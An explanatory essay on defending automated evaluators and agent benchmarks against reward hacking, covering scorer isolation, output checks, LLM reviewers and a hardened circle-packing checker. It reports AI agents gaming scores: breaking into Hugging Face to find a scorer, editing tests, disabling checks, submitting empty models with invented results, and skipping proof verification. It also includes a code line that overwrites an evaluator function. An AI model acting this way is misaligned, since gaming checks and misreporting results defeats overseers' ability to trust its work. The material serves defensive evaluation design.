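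If the scorer is withheld, an agent with enough freedom may go looking for it. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked. One incident can't show whether a visible scorer would have prevented the break-in. A proposer that only replies to prompts can't search for the code, but if the proposer is a coding agent with tools and network access, the designer also has to block its routes to the scorer.

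## Does isolating the scorer and checking outputs close the gap?

Isolating the scorer stops a candidate from changing the code that scores it. It can't repair a scoring rule that lacks a necessary check, but output checks can if somebody knows what to check. Together, the two protections can close the gap almost completely in circle packing, where the output shows whether the candidate solved the problem, but some of the gap remains in most other tasks.

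### How isolated scoring works

For circle packing, the harness starts a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. It copies in the candidate but none of the scoring code, cuts off the network, and limits time and memory. The candidate runs and writes its answer, 26 rows of three numbers, to a file. The harness then stops everything in the container and copies out only that file. A separate process loads a clean copy of the scoring code, reads the numbers and calculates the score. The candidate can still replace a function called `evaluate` in its own process, but this doesn't change the copy that calculates the score.

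The file must contain plain data because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold instructions that run when another program opens the file. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of exploits in agent benchmarks, repeatedly found evaluators that opened agents' files as pickles, which let the agents' code run during scoring.

A proposer that can edit files needs similar limits. *Harmony Harness* saves the evaluator, task definitions and tests before each proposer turn and restores them afterwards. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve the software around agents, lets the proposer read validation results but write only to its own workspace. Atinafu and Cohen measured leaks of test data separately from tampering, because an agent can train on test data without changing the evaluator.

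Some scores depend on more than the output. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a language model, in which candidates could change any part of the training program. The evaluator overrode their choices of training data, validation data and sequence length, and replaced their loss function (the formula that measures the model's errors) with its own. Overriding settings is weaker than using a separate scoring process, because the designers have to think of every setting a candidate could misuse.

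### What isolation leaves open

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much isolation helps by examining 419 exploit episodes from public agent runs on 178 tasks. For each episode, they worked out which protections would have made the exploit impossible. They considered four weaknesses that involve access: hidden information the agent can read, trusted files it can change, undeclared routes into the scorer, and rewards it can write itself. Scoring in a separate environment would have removed the exploits from 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks, depending on the weakness. Blocking the network would have removed only about 2 percent, because most of the exploits were local. These figures may be optimistic, since an agent that lost one route might have found another.

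None of the protections helped with evaluators that treat an error as a pass or with scoring rules that don't capture the task. In one case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Its submission turned on a debugging option that skips the final check. The isolated scorer rebuilt the project with that option on and gave an invalid proof full marks.

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports a similar pattern from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI searched its logs of past evaluations for cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, five models had edited test files, most often OpenAI's o4-mini. According to NIST, none of these edits worked, because the harness restores the tests before grading. But o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that didn't properly fix the problem.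 In one of them, it disabled an internal check instead of repairing the bug that made the check fail.

Isolating the scorer doesn't fix thin test coverage either. *Harmony Harness* describes a search that raised the score on 30 tasks from 46.7 to a perfect score, and calls the result an artifact. In other runs, the search repeatedly produced candidates that hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. These candidates don't need access to the scorer while they run, because the information is already in their code.

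### Output checks and edit limits

Often the missing check is whether the candidate did all the work. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the best program for scheduling database transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300. *Let the Barbarians In* describes a program that had to balance the load among a model's "experts", separate parts that share its work. It achieved a good balance by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight. An evaluator can prevent the first exploit by checking that every transaction appears exactly once. CacheCraft's repaired evaluator does a similar check when it counts the tokens a policy keeps.

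The evaluator should also calculate the score from its own data. In Cloudcast, another task in the token study, candidates plan cheap ways to copy data between cloud regions. The simulator took prices from the candidate's plan instead of from the network it had supplied, so a plan could understate its cost. Running the program again in a clean environment reproduced the false price, and only a comparison with the original network revealed it.

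In the same study, none of the 120 searches on circle packing ended with a program that had skipped the work, and neither did any of the 120 on a geometry problem about triangles. The evaluators for both tasks check the output. On a task about serving language-model requests, 22 of 120 searches ended with a program that had skipped the work, and some of these programs passed because of a rule that accepted programs answering only 2 percent of requests. Zero in 120 is good evidence for output checks, although a true rate of up to about 2.5 percent could still produce that result.

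A failed check should replace the candidate's score, not just reduce it. Google Cloud suggests applying penalties of −10,000 or −100,000 for failures. If the evaluator subtracts 10,000 from a reported sum of 10¹⁰, a score like those in some Vesper runs, the candidate still wins easily. Partial credit, which Google Cloud also recommends, has a similar weakness, because a program that passes four out of five tests stays in the archive even if the test it failed is the one that would expose an exploit.

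Edit limits reduce the amount of code a proposer can use for an exploit. The harness must enforce them when it applies an edit, since comment markers alone did not protect CacheCraft's selection function. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends small edits over full rewrites and advises removing code the search doesn't need. However, a better algorithm may require a change outside the editable block. Edit limits also don't prevent exploits inside the block, where a program could still set most of the weights to zero.

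### The rest of Google's list

Google Cloud recommends four tests that examine the program or how it runs. Its scan for forbidden Python features, such as `os` and `getattr`, is aimed at candidates that interfere with the scoring code, but Python offers other ways to do so. If the scorer and the candidate share a process, the candidate could import the evaluator and write

`evaluator.total = lambda radii: 1e10`

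This uses no forbidden feature, and it replaces the function that adds up the radii. But the scan would reject a legitimate program that calls `os.cpu_count()` to decide how many calculations to run in parallel. If scoring runs in a separate process, a designer can permit more of these features, because a candidate that misuses them can damage only its own container.

The test for unchanged code outside the editable block catches edits like the one to CacheCraft's locked function, but not code inside the block that replaces an outside function while the program runs. If the test compared text, it would also reject a candidate for changing a comment or a blank line outside the block. Google Cloud offers the alternative of comparing the parsed code, which ignores such differences.

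Running a program twice on the same input catches candidates that owe their score to a lucky random draw. It misses programs that fix a lucky seed found during the search or return stored answers, because their output is the same every time. A legitimate optimiser with a time limit may fail, since it can complete a different number of steps on each run. For such programs, the evaluator could require similar scores instead of identical outputs.

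The test for programs that finish within microseconds is meant to catch stored answers, which exploit thin test coverage. A program can evade it by waiting or doing useless calculations before it returns its answer, so a slow run is little evidence that the program is legitimate. A legitimate kernel for a graphics processor may also need only microseconds, so a fast run is only a reason to inspect the program.

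### How much does hardening reduce exploits?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents exploit an evaluator and whether several protections together reduce the rate. The four families of tasks are processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Each family has six steps, and the agent has a command line, Python and 15 minutes. All the tasks can be solved honestly, unlike the altered tasks in *ImpossibleBench*.

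The ordinary environment follows the common practice of keeping scoring scripts and other task files in a workspace the agent can read. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checks submissions, inferred that the script never loads the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results. This is targeting as defined here, because the agent exploited a missing check it had found in the code.

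The harder versions in the table involve more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities for exploits.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
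| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The smallest rates should be read with caution because they don't match the sample size the paper describes. With ten instances per family, or 60 scored steps, a single exploit would be 1.7 percent of a family's steps, but the paper reports rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3 in every family. The large gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is more believable than the ranking of models near zero.

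Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways. He moved the scorer outside the agent's sandbox with strict rules for reading its output, removed unnecessary files, verified intermediate steps, and randomised file names or added one-time codes. Together, these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and task success barely changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). The standard rates in the table average only 4.6 percent, so the 6.5 percent must come from a different mix of runs.

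The stricter scoring boundary had the largest effect of the four measures, lowering the rate to 3.8 percent. If the measures had worked independently, their separate effects would have multiplied to give a combined rate of about 1.3 percent. The measured rate was 0.8 percent, which suggests that they complement each other slightly.

Some of the reduction follows from how the benchmark counts exploits. In one baseline run, o3 found a metadata folder with the answers to a log search and copied them. The benchmark counts reading that folder as an exploit, and the hardened environment doesn't contain the folder. Removing it is still useful, and o3 then solved the task honestly, but this doesn't show that o3 had become less inclined to look for shortcuts.

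The result also comes from agents that worked alone. At a rate of 0.8 percent, a program search with 1,500 candidates would still produce about 12 exploits, and selection would keep any that scored well. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve, unless evaluators improve too.

### Review by a second model or a person

A reviewer can catch an exploit that no automatic check anticipated. On CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-4o had to use a particular security flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server failed. The attempt passed because the evaluator checked only whether the server was down. A reader of the log could see that GPT-4o had not used the intended flaw.

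CAISI found this case by using language models as reviewers. In the system NIST (2025) describes, several models receive the full log, the official score, the intended solution and a list of known cheats for the benchmark, plus a category for anything else. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. People confirmed every successful case CAISI reported, although the models may have missed others.

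NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. A reviewer in a program search can use the same standard and decide only whether the candidate does the intended task, which is easier than deciding whether the proposer targeted a flaw.

NIST recommends that evaluators review logs, close loopholes and state the rules clearly. Its steps include restoring files used for scoring, adding tests the agent doesn't know about, and removing files that reveal answers. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline because o3 had looked up newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair. NIST also warns that rules can be too strict. CAISI's prompt for CVE-Bench had banned looking up "any additional information", although CAISI staff considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. More precise rules reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

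Reviewers need evidence beyond what the agent wrote. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model each agent's log and official result, and the model correctly judged whether the agent had used an exploit only 36 percent of the time. Their system, which also recorded file access and where each reward came from, was right in 96 percent of the cases where it reached a verdict. They chose tasks where the setup alone couldn't settle the question, so a reviewer would probably do better on obvious exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, the agent's visible reasoning contained no explanation for 28 percent of exploits.

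The timing of a review also matters. Vesper reviews candidates after scoring and bars flagged ones from becoming parents. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine-learning work, o3-mini examines the code before it runs, and flagged code receives −0.5 without running. The team added this step after models had learned to submit a shuffled copy of the sample answers. An early review saves compute and can't be influenced by a high score, but it also can't take the program's output into account, so a legitimate program that looks suspicious can be penalized without being run.

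If a reviewer decides which candidates survive, it becomes part of the evaluator, and the search can exploit its mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, with a second model scoring the answers. Some of the evolved prompts confused the second model too, so it rated safe answers as unsafe and the search kept those prompts. A judge that compared answers with each other was harder to fool.

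Even a good reviewer is imperfect and will probably let an exploit through in a long search. A person or a different model should check the final winner, and the search should receive no feedback from that check.

### Patching the evaluator after each exploit

When a reviewer finds an exploit, the designer can add a check that blocks it, remove the affected programs from the archive, and restart the search. This fixes a flaw the search had already found, and often related ones. For example, a check that every transaction appears exactly once blocks programs that schedule three transactions as well as programs that schedule 299.

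A narrower patch may block only the example exploit. In the Lean case, the designer could reject any submission that mentions the debugging option. Zheng and colleagues argue that this treats a symptom, and that the evaluator should instead control which settings a submission can include. Similarly, BenchJack's patches stopped the original exploits, but most left many tasks exploitable.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well BenchJack's list of eight flaw types covers real exploits. They ran it on three benchmarks and compared its findings with exploits that people had confirmed in agents' logs. On a benchmark whose tasks were all variants of one environment, BenchJack found every link in the exploit in 94 percent of cases. On Terminal-Bench 3, whose tasks are more varied, it did so in only 23 percent, compared with 77 percent for BenchShield, which traces how an agent's influence could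 reach the score. BenchShield's developers made these measurements themselves, but the results suggest that a list of known flaws works best on evaluators similar to those it came from.

The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed, can give a rough chance that the next exploit found will be of a new kind. If researchers have found 40 exploits, and six are the only known examples of their kind, that chance is about 6/40, or 15 percent. But the estimate assumes that the search continues to produce exploits in the same way. Patching an evaluator changes which programs score well, and a new proposer may notice flaws the old one missed. A long list of repaired exploits therefore can't guarantee that the next search will be safe.

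### Circle packing with every protection in place

Circle packing is an unusually favourable case, because the designer can write down everything that makes a packing valid. A hardened evaluator would work like this:

1. Run the candidate in a container and accept only a text file with 26 rows of three numbers. Reject NaN, infinite values, and missing or extra rows.
2. Require every radius *r* to lie between 0 and 0.5. The upper limit follows from the boundary test anyway, but a separate check can reveal a bug in that test.
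3. Subtract 10⁻¹² from every radius to allow for rounding errors. Reject the packing if any radius becomes negative.
4. Check that each circle lies inside the square, so *r* ≤ *x* ≤ 1 − *r* and *r* ≤ *y* ≤ 1 − *r*.
5. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, check that (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)² ≥ (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)².
6. Add up the reduced radii and ignore any sum the candidate reports.
7. Compare the total with the best known packing and with the proven limit of about 2.877.

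The evaluator should accept a packing only when the comparisons in steps 4 and 5 are true. An evaluator that rejects a packing only when it detects an overlap would let NaN through if step 1 failed. Step 5 compares squares to avoid square roots, so the evaluator can use exact fractions without a tolerance.

Without step 3, an exact test would reject many legitimate packings, because most circles in a good packing touch and rounding can make them overlap slightly. Shrinking the circles reduces the sum of their radii by only 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. A candidate with a less precise optimiser can shrink its own circles before returning them, and the task description should mention this.

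A tolerance, by contrast, raises the score a candidate can reach. If the evaluator lets circles overlap each other and the boundary by up to τ, a candidate can enlarge each of the 26 radii by τ/2 and add 13τ to its score. With τ = 10⁻⁶, the gain is 0.000013, almost twice the margin by which Vesper's best accepted score beat the Packomania record.

A total above 2.877 that passes every other test means the evaluator has a bug, and the harness should stop the search. A total between the record and that limit could be a discovery, as AlphaEvolve's improvement was, but the harness should keep the program out of the parent pool until a second, independently written checker confirms the packing.

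This evaluator doesn't need to scan for forbidden features, run the program a second time or set a minimum run time, because a program that returns stored coordinates has still produced a valid packing, which was the whole task. The remaining risks are that the checker has errors or that a program escapes the container.

The same approach can't guarantee that a noise filter works on every signal, because the evaluator can test it on only some signals. A filter fitted to those signals, like the one tuned to the grader's seeds, can pass a clean scorer without breaking any rule.
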